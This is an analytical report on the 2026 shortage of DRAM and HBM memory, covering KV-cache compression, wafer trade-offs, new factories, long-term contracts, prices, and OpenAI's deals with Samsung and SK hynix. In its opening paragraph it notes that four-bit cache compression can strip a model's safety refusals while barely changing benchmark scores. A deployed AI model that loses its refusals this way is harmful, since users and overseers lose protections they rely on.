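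Four-bit caches can also perform badly. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) tested vLLM's standard four-bit format on H200 GPUs, which have no circuits for four-bit arithmetic. The format slowed serving, and one model, Qwen2.5, scored zero on a mathematics test. A more careful method avoided both problems. However, according to the paper, compressing the cache can remove a model's safety refusals while barely changing its ordinary scores, and the paper includes no test for this.

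*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's models kept a median of 99.36% of the original model's accuracy with a four-bit cache and 99.52% with an eight-bit cache. Nvidia still made eight bits the default because the eight-bit software was faster and more mature. Savings reported in papers can therefore take some time to reach data centers.

Larger savings come from changing the model's design. In each layer of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the 64 query heads, which look things up in the cache, share four KV heads. If each query head had its own KV head, the 25 GB conversation would take 404 GB. The 27-billion-weight model just mentioned keeps a KV cache in only 16 of its 64 layers.

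The Chinese company DeepSeek has reduced the cache the most. At one million tokens, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and the smaller one, V4-Flash, needs 7%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) then cut V4-Flash's cache to about a quarter of its size by storing numbers in four bits and letting several layers share one cache. Its main cache needs 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 GB for a million tokens. It also needs a small cache for recent text, which does not grow with the conversation. If Microsoft's Deep Research sessions had run on a model like this, the main caches would have needed about 1.4 TB instead of 501.8 TB.

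A service can also move idle caches out of HBM. Nvidia's Dynamo software, released in 2025, sends infrequently used caches to the CPU's memory or to flash drives. In January 2026 Nvidia added a storage system, CMX, which holds about 9,600 TB per rack. This frees space in HBM but increases demand for conventional DRAM and flash.

Deleting idle caches can save a lot of memory with little extra computation. Arya and colleagues replayed the Deep Research logs with a rule that deleted any cache left unused for an hour. Peak memory fell from 501.8 to 140.8 TB, while the share of calls that had to process their context from the beginning rose only from 4.07% to 4.53%. When they limited memory to a tenth of what the busiest hour needed, deleting the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to start over. Keeping four-bit copies of those caches instead lowered that share to 13.6%.

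Stacked flash memory may eventually replace some HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM4, and be read at a similar speed. Flash wears out when it is rewritten often, so it would suit model weights, which stay the same during inference, but not the KV cache, which changes with every token.

### Whether savings reduce demand

In March 2026, investors worried that compression would hurt memory makers. After Google announced a compression method called TurboQuant, Micron's shares fell 7% and those of the flash maker SanDisk fell 11%, Financial News (2026) reported. In Citi's *Episode 73 TRANSCRIPT*, the bank's analyst Peter Lee argued instead that people would find more uses for cheaper AI and so need more memory. He compared this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain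 to burn more coal.

DeepSeek's models offer some support for Lee's view. The company used V4's smaller cache to offer million-token contexts as a routine feature. V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter of V4-Flash's cache per token, but DeepSeek used part of the memory this saved to enlarge the main network from 284 billion weights to 552 billion.

Use is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is rising about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a given model is rising 3.4-fold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. If the need for cache grew as fast as demand for tokens, a 3.5-fold saving would offset about six and a half months of growth. DeepSeek's recent V4.1-Flash saves much more, needing only about 2% of V3.2's cache at a million tokens. A company that adopted such a design could need less cache even as its traffic grew rapidly,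 but it would still have to store the weights.

In 2026, at least, the savings from compression have not left memory makers with unsold chips. DRAM shipments were barely growing, and prices soared as buyers competed for an almost fixed supply. A company that needs less memory per user can serve more users with the chips it has, and other buyers will take any it gives up. Compression could still lower prices, but total purchases would fall only if the savings exceeded growth in use for long enough to satisfy the buyers who are now going without.

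## Why memory makers could not meet demand

By 2026 the memory makers had plenty of money to expand and more orders than they could fill. But they could not increase output quickly, because HBM takes up far more factory capacity per gigabyte than other DRAM and a new factory takes years to build.

### How much silicon HBM needs

The best-known figure for how much factory capacity HBM uses comes from Micron, which says HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same number of bits. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* traces the figure to June 2024 and notes that it applies to HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. In 2026 Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said the ratio was more than three and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). His colleague Sumit Sadana repeated the three-to-one figure for HBM3E in August and said the ratio would approach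 four to one as Micron moved through HBM4 and into HBM4E, the next version, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). That puts the ratio for HBM4 between three and four to one.

Much of the difference comes from the design of the chip. DRAM chips divide their storage into banks, blocks that can work at the same time. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks and a DDR5 chip has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), which covered a talk by the Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni. Running so many banks in parallel requires wide data paths, more power wiring and vertical connections between layers, all of which take up silicon that could otherwise store data. In return, one HBM3E chip can deliver 256 gigabytes per second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 chip. Sreeramaneni said Micron could close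 the gap in storage density only by giving up performance, which it would not do.

Stacking wastes more silicon. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of being attached without a fault, the whole stack has about an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of being fault-free. Each failure can waste a dozen good chips. With 16 layers, the chance falls to about 85%.

The next generations of HBM will tighten supply further. On its October 29 earnings call, two days before Altman's visit, Samsung said that HBM4E and HBM5 would have larger chips and many more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). Fewer large chips fit on a wafer, and each extra wiring layer requires more passes through the factory's machines, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers a month. Samsung called the resulting limit on supply unavoidable. It plans to start mass production of HBM4E in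 the first half of 2027, and Micron's schedule has HBM5 following in 2028.

### The trade-off with conventional DRAM

The table shows the output of a hypothetical factory that starts 100 wafers a month, before and after it moves 20 of them to HBM. One unit is the number of bits on a conventional wafer. An HBM wafer yields a third of a unit at a ratio of three to one, or a quarter at four to one.

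| Output in units | 10 wafers for HBM | 30 wafers for HBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 90 | 70 | −22% |
| HBM at 3:1 | 3.3 | 10 | +200% |
| All DRAM at 3:1 | 93.3 | 80 | −14% |
| HBM at 4:1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | +200% |
| All DRAM at 4:1 | 92.5 | 77.5 | −16% |

The factory triples its HBM but makes 14% less memory overall. To triple its HBM without cutting conventional output, it would have to start 120 wafers a month, 20% more than before. The higher ratio makes little difference in the table, but it matters if customers need a fixed amount of HBM. Ten units of HBM take 30 of the factory's 100 wafers at three to one and 40 at four to one, which leaves 60 for everything else.

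The real shift is similar in size. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates the following shares for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |

If the total number of wafers stayed the same, the number left for conventional DRAM would fall by 15% in two years. The shares imply that an average conventional wafer held about 2.5 times as many bits as an HBM wafer in 2025, rising to 2.9 times in 2026 and 2027. These ratios are lower than Micron's, probably because Micron compares HBM with DDR5 made on the same process, while the industry average includes older chips that store less.

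Total capacity is growing slowly, by 10 to 15% a year according to TrendForce (2025), which drew on the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. At that rate, memory makers can still raise conventional output a little while they expand HBM. This is consistent with total DRAM shipments, which grew about 4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

HBM itself will remain scarce even with 30% of the wafers. In August TrendForce forecast that shipments would grow by 50 to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. Part of the increase will go into giving each accelerator more memory. TrendForce had expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry 384 GB, up from Rubin's 288 GB, but later reported that Nvidia might use less. At 384 GB, the same supply of HBM would equip a quarter fewer GPUs than at 288 GB, so 50 to 60% more HBM would equip only 13 to 20% more GPUs.

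The makers could move wafers from HBM back to conventional DRAM, but that would make HBM even scarcer. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of HBM has brought in less revenue than a wafer of DDR5 for server modules since the first quarter of 2026, which has given the makers a reason to switch. It expected them to divide their wafers according to the HBM prices they could get for 2027.

### Why more factories did not open in 2026

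A maker can get more bits out of an existing factory by moving to a newer process that packs memory cells closer together. TrendForce expected most of 2026's growth to come from this, because makers had little room to start more wafers. Micron's next process should fit roughly a quarter more bits into the same area, but it will not reach volume production until the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026). Micron also told investors in June that new processes were adding bits more slowly than before.

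To process more wafers, memory makers need more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Jaejune Kim, who runs Samsung's memory sales, said on the company's July 30 earnings call that a new factory takes more than three years to go from the start of construction to production. The company has to get permits, put up the building, install the air and chemical systems, and then bring in and adjust the machines. Micron listed permits and a shortage of skilled workers among its obstacles on its June call, according to Moomoo's transcript.

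A factory meant to add supply in 2026 therefore had to be under way by about 2023, when the makers were losing money. People had already bought computers and phones during the pandemic, so demand fell and DRAM prices collapsed. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023 and SK hynix nearly 8 trillion. SK hynix had already announced that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Micron reduced its spending too, and Samsung cut production. Samsung kept its total investment high through the slump, but stopped work on its fifth factory at Pyeongtaek in early 2024 and resumed only in November 2025.

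Caution after the slump also played a part. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes some of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that the large makers put profits and advanced products ahead of volume. This caution is hard to separate from the physical limits, because a company that decided against a factory in 2023 could not undo the decision in 2026. Money is no longer an obstacle. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three makers' DRAM businesses will generate about $300 billion in cash in 2026 after investment, 65% more than in the entire previous decade.

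### Spending and opening dates

Samsung said on its October 29 call that it expects to spend 84.4 trillion won (about $63 billion) on buildings and equipment in 2026, 60% more than in 2025. The chip division accounts for 76.8 trillion won of that, but it is also building a contract chip factory in Taylor, Texas, so not all of the money is for memory. About two thirds of the division's spending falls in the second half of the year, too late to add to 2026 output.

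Samsung told investors that it expects the chip industry's investment to rise sharply in 2027, but that this will add little to memory output even in 2028 because it takes too long to get from construction to finished wafers.

Micron's spending is rising too. It invested roughly $10.8 billion in the quarter that ended on September 3, measured as operating cash flow minus free cash flow. On its September 30 earnings call, Micron announced about $25 billion for the following six months and more for the six after that, with most of the increase going to buildings. This money will not help buyers in 2027, because the buildings need machines before they can produce chips, but it will shorten the wait later. If demand weakens, Micron can delay buying the machines.

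In June 2026, SK hynix and Samsung announced a much larger plan to spend a combined 800 trillion won ($599 billion) on a chipmaking hub in southwestern Korea (Associated Press, *Samsung reports record $80.5 billion quarterly profit as AI chip demand surges*, Fortune, 2026). If the first factory there takes three years to build, it cannot produce anything before mid-2029.

These are the main DRAM factories due earlier, plus Micron's New York site. The companies gave these dates between November 2025 and January 2026, and some may have changed since.

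| Maker | Factory | Planned opening or first production |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Early 2026 |
| SK hynix | First factory at Yongin | First cleanroom in February 2027 |
| Micron | First new factory in Boise, Idaho | Mid-2027 |
| Samsung | Fifth factory at Pyeongtaek | 2028 |
| Micron | Second new factory in Boise | End of 2028 |
| Micron | First factory near Syracuse, New York | About 2030 |

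Output rises slowly after a factory opens, because the maker installs machines in stages and needs months to bring the share of working chips up to a normal level. This is probably why TrendForce, in its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), did not expect significant new wafer capacity until after the second half of 2028, although two of the factories are due to open in 2027. Liang (2026) reported in *Micron*, for DIGITIMES, that Micron's executives also gave 2028 as the earliest date for meaningful new supply.

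### What Chinese makers can add

CXMT, the Chinese company whose share of DRAM revenue almost doubled in a year, is the only large newcomer. CXMT and Taiwan's Nanya were both building factories in June, but TrendForce warned in its bulletin that CXMT faced technical uncertainties. American and allied export controls keep it from buying some of the best chipmaking equipment, including the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its three larger rivals use to print their finest circuits. CXMT has to print fine patterns in more steps on older machines, which makes each wafer slower and more expensive to produce.

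CXMT can still ease the shortage of conventional DRAM, because a Chinese phone maker that buys from CXMT leaves more of Samsung's output for other buyers. CXMT can do much less for American AI companies in the near term, because accelerator designers have to test and approve an HBM supplier before using its stacks, and CXMT started in HBM years after the Korean makers.

### Forecasts of how long the shortage will last

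Samsung expects AI-related demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and expects supply to be tight in 2028 as well, according to *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in September that 2027 and 2028 would both be much tighter than 2026. Three weeks later, Micron's technology chief, Scott DeBoer, said, "We actually do not see a time when it comes into balance" (EconoTimes).

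In June the research firm TrendForce expected the undersupply to last until new factories add wafers in late 2028 or after, and IDC, another research firm, expected it to continue "beyond 2027 in key segments". Some analysts expect the shortage to end as late as 2030.

The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. Samsung said its view of 2028 summarized what various market research firms thought, and those firms rely heavily on what memory makers and their customers tell them about factories and orders.

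The makers also benefit when people believe the shortage will be long. A customer who expects scarcity until 2028 has a good reason to sign a multiyear contract now, at today's prices, and investors will pay more for the shares. TechInsights expects the three makers to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and they would lose much of it if supply caught up with demand early. But Samsung and Micron are spending tens of billions of dollars of their own money on the assumption that demand will last, so they probably believe what they say.

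TrendForce and IDC sell market research, and IDC's article advertises a webinar on memory prices. A shortage brings them readers, but a crash would too, so they have less reason than the makers to favor one forecast. Large buyers have the opposite interest from the makers, because makers who expected a glut would accept lower prices and shorter contracts.

Supply forecasts are more reliable than demand forecasts because any new factory that will produce much in 2027 or 2028 is already under construction, and analysts can count them. Micron expects DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028. Samsung forecast DRAM growth of about 15 to 20% for the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, apparently also in bits. With supply growing this much, the shortage will last through 2028 only if demand keeps growing very fast.

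### Earlier booms and the risk of a slump

The memory industry has gone through repeated booms and slumps, and long construction times make them worse. High prices lead all the makers to build at once, and their factories open together a few years later. Because the money is already spent by then, a maker usually loses less by running a new factory and selling cheaply than by leaving it idle, so prices can fall a long way before anyone cuts output.

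The boom of 2017 and 2018 is the closest precedent, because cloud companies' data centers drove much of it. TelecomLead's *AI Boom to Drive Memory Market to $551.6 bn by 2026* reports TrendForce's view that the current cycle is significantly different. The earlier boom ended when the cloud companies found they had enough memory in stock and slowed their purchases. In November 2018 the industry's statistics organization, WSTS, forecast that memory revenue would fall by 0.3% in 2019. It fell by 32.6%, according to Silicon Almanac. WSTS was forecasting only about a year ahead, so a forecast made in 2026 for 2028 needs a wide margin of error.

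Double ordering could be hiding a similar turn today. A buyer that expects to get half of what it asks for may ask for twice as much, or place the same order with two suppliers. The extra orders look like demand until supply improves and the buyer cancels them. Memory makers cannot easily tell from their orders whether the American cloud companies needed all the extra server modules they ordered in the third quarter or were building a reserve.

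The risk is greatest for products such as DDR5 modules, which a customer can buy from any of the three makers. HBM is harder to order twice because each maker's stacks must be approved separately for each accelerator. Custom designs, which begin with HBM4E, will make it harder still, since Sadana expects customers to work with only one or two suppliers on a project. Contracts that require customers to pay even if they don't take the chips also discourage inflated orders, at least for the volumes they cover.

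Even if every order is genuine, the buyers could change their plans. A few companies account for a very large part of demand. In October TrendForce projected that the nine largest cloud companies would invest $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. If AI brought in less revenue than they hoped, several of them might cut back in the same year. Phone and computer makers would buy some of the unsold memory, because high prices have forced them to use less than they would like, but they could not pay what AI companies pay. According to Tom's Hardware, price increases slowed in the third quarter, even though supply had not improved, because consumer electronics companies had reached the limit of what they could pass on to customers.

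A cut in AI spending would do the most damage in 2028 or 2029, when the factories now under construction reach full production. Some investors are already worried. Samsung's shares fell on October 29 although it had just reported a record profit and predicted a worse shortage (The Irish Times, *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening*, 2026). South Korea's central bank has warned that the country's economy is becoming too dependent on chips, and that this could deepen the harm from any downturn in AI.

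## How contracts and prices divided the scarce supply

Because output was nearly fixed, a customer could get much more memory only if others got less. How much memory each customer received, and what it paid, depended largely on its type of contract and when it had signed.

### How memory is sold

On the spot market, traders and distributors sell chips for immediate delivery at the day's price. Small electronics firms buy there, as do larger ones that have run short. Spot buyers have no guaranteed future supply, so they are the most exposed in a shortage.

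Big computer and phone makers need steady deliveries, so they usually agree with a memory maker on a volume for the year and then negotiate the price each quarter. Research firms such as TrendForce survey these deals and publish the results as "contract prices". *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that in 2026 memory makers delivered the volumes they had agreed with computer makers but charged more each quarter. TrendForce, whose research the article reports, thinks supply for personal computers could shrink in 2027 as memory makers move capacity to server memory.

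An agreed volume can also be too small. Computer shipments in late 2025 beat expectations, and by February even big manufacturers with secured allocations were running down their stocks, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). The timing of contracts mattered too. American phone brands had started settling theirs late in 2025, but Chinese brands were still negotiating in February, when TrendForce expected the price of phone memory to rise about 90% in one quarter.

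Accelerator designers negotiate HBM contracts with the memory makers on a separate, annual schedule, and the talks can start long before the year they cover. Nvidia opened its talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, so early HBM3E prices for 2026 were low, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025). Conventional DRAM prices then rose sharply while the makers were still selling HBM at prices agreed before the market tightened. TrendForce noted that the makers had the advantage by the second quarter of 2026, when the talks turned to HBM4 for 2027.

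### What a long-term agreement fixes

A long-term agreement reserves part of a maker's output for one customer for several years. The customer promises to buy a certain volume and usually pays some money in advance. The price can change, but the contract may limit how far. According to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026), the two sides typically renegotiate the price every year or half-year.

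Suppose a contract sets a floor of $80 and a ceiling of $130 for a memory module. The customer pays $130 even if the market price climbs to $200, and $80 even if it falls to $50. A "take-or-pay" clause would also require the customer to pay something for modules it no longer wanted.

All three large makers now offer agreements of about five years, but their terms differ. The terms below are from 박's August 2026 article, and the numbers of signed agreements are the latest available for each company.

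| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, extended by one year annually | Usually five years | Mostly 2026 to 2030 |
| Price limits | Floor for conventional products | Vary by customer and product | Floor and ceiling |
| Customer's commitment | Prepayment | Deposit | Prepayment and take-or-pay |
| Agreements signed | 10 (October) | 14 (October) | 16 (July) |

Fourteen of Micron's agreements had a combined minimum value of about $100 billion, and its customers made $22 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash. A cloud company can afford such terms more easily than a small router manufacturer can, but the agreements are no longer only for AI companies, and Micron has signed one with the carmaker GM.

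By late 2026 some customers with contracts were paying less than the market price. 蘇 reports that certain sellers' server memory prices would rise more slowly than average in the fourth quarter because their contracts limited prices. In return, the customers accepted price floors, which could leave them paying more than the market price in a slump. Nobody knows yet how well these contracts would hold up if prices collapsed and many customers wanted to renegotiate at once.

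Buyers without an agreement compete for the chips that makers have not reserved. At the start of 2026, American cloud companies were locking in capacity and forcing other buyers to accept higher prices, according to TrendForce research in StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications*.

The position of such buyers may have worsened since then. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. The sources were probably describing the share left for customers outside the big contracts, since the makers expected their total shipments to grow. Samsung expected to ship 15 to 20% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third, and SK hynix forecast an increase in the mid-20s percent, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM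 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*.

### What Samsung and SK hynix had sold by October 2026

Two days before Altman's visit, Samsung told investors that it had sold all its 2027 HBM output at its target prices and that customers were still asking for more. It had signed long-term agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten others, some of which were close to signing, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Phone, car and network equipment companies were now joining the data center operators. Samsung wants such agreements to cover 60 to 70% of its capacity in 2030 and said this target was becoming achievable.

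Samsung did not name the ten customers. In the summer it had finished negotiating with five data center companies and was close to agreement with five AI companies. 박 reported in August that people in the industry guessed the AI companies might include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom.

On its October 28 earnings call, SK hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). That claim included volumes that customers were still negotiating. Its agreements with 14 customers covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix considered the unsigned volumes very likely to become orders because they came from customers' specific purchasing plans, although customers can change a plan more easily than a contract.

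SK hynix also plans to keep the contracted share at about the present level and use the rest of its capacity flexibly as the market changes, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026). A buyer without an agreement could therefore still get memory from SK hynix in 2028, but it would have to outbid others or persuade the company that it was worth supplying.

The company had said much the same a year earlier, in October 2025, when it called its HBM, other DRAM and flash "virtually sold out" for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). In 2026, however, it was able to move capacity from delayed HBM4 to server and low-power DRAM. "Sold out" means customers want all the planned output, but makers can still change what they produce and who gets it.

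On the same call, SK hynix said customers wanted "more than double that of what we can supply today". The remark almost certainly refers to HBM, although some reports applied it to memory in general. Jie quotes Kim Ki-tae, who runs HBM sales, on this point, and 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report the remark as part of an answer about HBM stacks. Inflated orders could account for part of the excess demand.

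### DRAM prices since autumn 2025

At the end of October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast of how much conventional DRAM contract prices would rise in the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. They rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The highest quarterly increases in earlier booms had been around 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

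The table combines that result with later estimates and forecasts. The second-quarter figure comes from press reports that TrendForce cited, as summarized in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The figures for the second half of 2026 come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and those for 2027 from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

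| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM prices from the previous quarter | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Result |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | Forecast, February 2026 |
| Q2 2026 | About +80% | Press reports |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate, October 2026 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast, October 2026 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | Forecast, November 2026 |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | Forecast, November 2026 |
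| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | Forecast, November 2026 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | Forecast, November 2026 |

The 80% figure for the second quarter may be too high. The same reports put the third-quarter increase at about 40%, far above TrendForce's estimate. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that server DRAM prices would rise about 270% over 2026, which implies a second-quarter increase of only about 50% if the other quarters followed the table. With either figure, conventional DRAM cost roughly five to six times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier.

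If the 2027 forecasts are right, price increases will slow but memory will stay expensive, ending that year 8 to 31% above its price at the end of 2026. TrendForce badly underestimated the start of this boom, first forecasting a price increase of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026 and then raising the figure to 90–95%. The slowdown it now expects is still plausible, because computer and phone makers can't pay much more, and Counterpoint also expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

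### HBM prices in 2027

HBM prices are catching up. In September TrendForce forecast that HBM's average selling price would rise 121% in 2027 (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). In November it put the increase at 122%, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The one-point difference may just be rounding.

Part of the 121% increase comes from customers moving to a more expensive product, so it is a poor guide to what any one customer will pay. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51% of shipments in 2027 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. If HBM4 averages $4.25, the middle of that range, the rest must average about $3.13 for the overall average to reach $3.70. That is almost double the 2026 average, so most buyers would pay much more whichever generation they chose. If HBM4 averages $5.50, the rest would average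 only $1.83, and prices for older products would hardly have risen.

Other forecasts are lower. In August the investment bank UBS predicted a rise of about 79%, and analysts cited by the Korean outlet Bloter expected more than 50%, TrendForce reported.

The $1.67 is less than the $1.90 per gigabit that Counterpoint calculated for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, which is unusual because HBM is much harder to make. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a yearly average and the other covers a single quarter. But SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors that the 2027 contracts would narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and conventional DRAM, so he apparently expected some of it to remain.

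### Where the money went

According to Evertiq's figures, buyers spent about $150 billion more on DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, for almost the same amount of memory.

Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of 147.1 trillion, a margin of 72%. Analysts believe the division's contract chipmaking and chip design businesses were still losing money, so memory alone probably earned more.

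Samsung as a whole earned 107.4 trillion won, which leaves only 0.9 trillion for everything outside the chip division, including phones, televisions and appliances. Those businesses have to buy memory too. The price of memory is unlikely to be the only reason for their weak results, but the shortage was clearly helping the chip division much more than the rest of Samsung.

SK hynix (2026) reported a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, up from 11.4 trillion a year earlier. Revenue was 104.6 trillion won, giving an operating margin of 80%. The company planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

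The large cloud companies pay much of this. TrendForce expected their capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they invest in 2026, they would invest $150 in 2027. Memory spending would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on other equipment and buildings would fall from $53 to $48. The supply of server DRAM and HBM would grow by only 27%.

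The cloud companies can pass some of the cost on to the AI developers that rent their machines. Suppliers are raising prices as well. TrendForce cited a Bloomberg report that Nvidia planned to charge at least 15% more for its Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell servers in early 2027.

### Computers, phones and memory for consumers

Higher chip prices take some months to reach the shops because manufacturers first use up their older, cheaper stock. In July 2026, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* predicted that laptop prices would rise across the board as manufacturers began using the more expensive parts. It also forecast that phone makers would raise prices in the third quarter and sell fewer phones as a result.

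By October, memory costs were hurting laptop sales and phone production, and computer brands were putting smaller flash drives in their mainstream models, according to Evertiq. 蘇 reports that some brands were considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to save money, although its manufacturers were cutting production.

Weaker sales did not free enough memory to bring prices down. Phone makers ordered less, but memory makers moved capacity to servers at the same time, so phone memory stayed scarce. Computer makers feared that 2027 would be worse, so they kept buying heavily even as laptop sales weakened. Samsung expects memory demand from phones and computers to fall somewhat in 2027, according to 박 and 박 (2026), in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판..10개사와 메모리 LTA 협상"(종합)*.

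To economize in a similar way, AI chip companies are considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. But according to 박's article on HBM prices, the shorter stacks will cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte because each one still needs a base die.

In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its business selling memory modules and drives for people to install in their own computers. It planned to keep shipping to shops until the end of February 2026 and said that the closure would improve supply for its larger, strategic customers. Micron continued to make the chips and sell them to computer makers, so the closure did not reduce the world's supply. But people who wanted to upgrade an old computer lost a major brand while prices were rising steeply.

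The large makers were also leaving the market for the simple DRAM used in televisions and set-top boxes. Buyers turned to Taiwanese suppliers, but TrendForce found that the extra DDR4, an older generation of memory, from these suppliers did not make up for what the large makers had withdrawn.

### Whether the shortage is "crushing"

"Crushing" is a fair word for the position of small manufacturers that buy memory without long-term agreements. They face prices several times higher than a year ago, they cannot easily afford large deposits, and chipmakers may cut their supplies further. But the evidence about these companies is thin, because Han's sources are unnamed and the available price surveys do not count how many small firms have stopped production or closed.

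The shortage is severe for computer and phone makers. They have lost sales and made their products worse to control costs, but the largest still received the volumes they had agreed for 2026. Their position could become much harder in 2027 if memory makers offer them less.

Consumers can still buy laptops and phones, but they pay more, often get less storage, and may keep an old device longer. This is a burden, especially for people with little money, but "crushing" overstates it for most buyers.

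Cloud companies are spending an extraordinary share of their budgets on memory, but they are getting more of it, and their purchases are a main reason that others cannot. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules together will take 51% of all DRAM output in 2026, measured in bits. AI companies that rent from cloud companies, or that need memory for their own chips, may be in a weaker position, depending on what they have reserved.

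## What OpenAI needed from Samsung

OpenAI and Samsung have announced only one memory agreement, a letter of intent that obliges neither side to buy or sell. They signed it on October 1, 2025, a year before Altman's seminar in Yongin. How much more memory OpenAI needed by October 2026 depends on how much its data centers and its own chip will use, and on how much of that other companies buy on its behalf.

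### The letters of intent of October 2025

In its announcement, OpenAI said that Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production of advanced memory, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month" between them. OpenAI did not promise to buy that output, and it gave no price or deadline.

Samsung (2025) said OpenAI's projected demand might reach "up to" 900,000 wafers a month, which Samsung would help to meet with its whole range of DRAM. But SK Group (2025) treated all 900,000 as wafers for HBM, more than double what the industry could then produce, and left the actual volumes to later talks. Both groups quoted the same total, so adding their figures would count it twice.

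Kim Yong-beom, a senior adviser to South Korea's president, told reporters that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). He probably meant the monthly rate OpenAI hoped to reach by 2029, since OpenAI, Samsung and SK all gave a monthly figure. On its own, his remark could also mean 900,000 wafers for the whole year, a twelfth of the announced rate.

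Some reports confused wafers with chips. A summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI ropes in Samsung, SK Hynix to source memory chips for Stargate* says the companies would make up to 900,000 HBM chips a month. A wafer holds hundreds of chips, so the mistake makes the target hundreds of times too small. Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses 96 memory chips, in eight stacks of twelve, so 900,000 chips would be enough for only about 9,400 GPUs.

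### How many accelerators the target would equip

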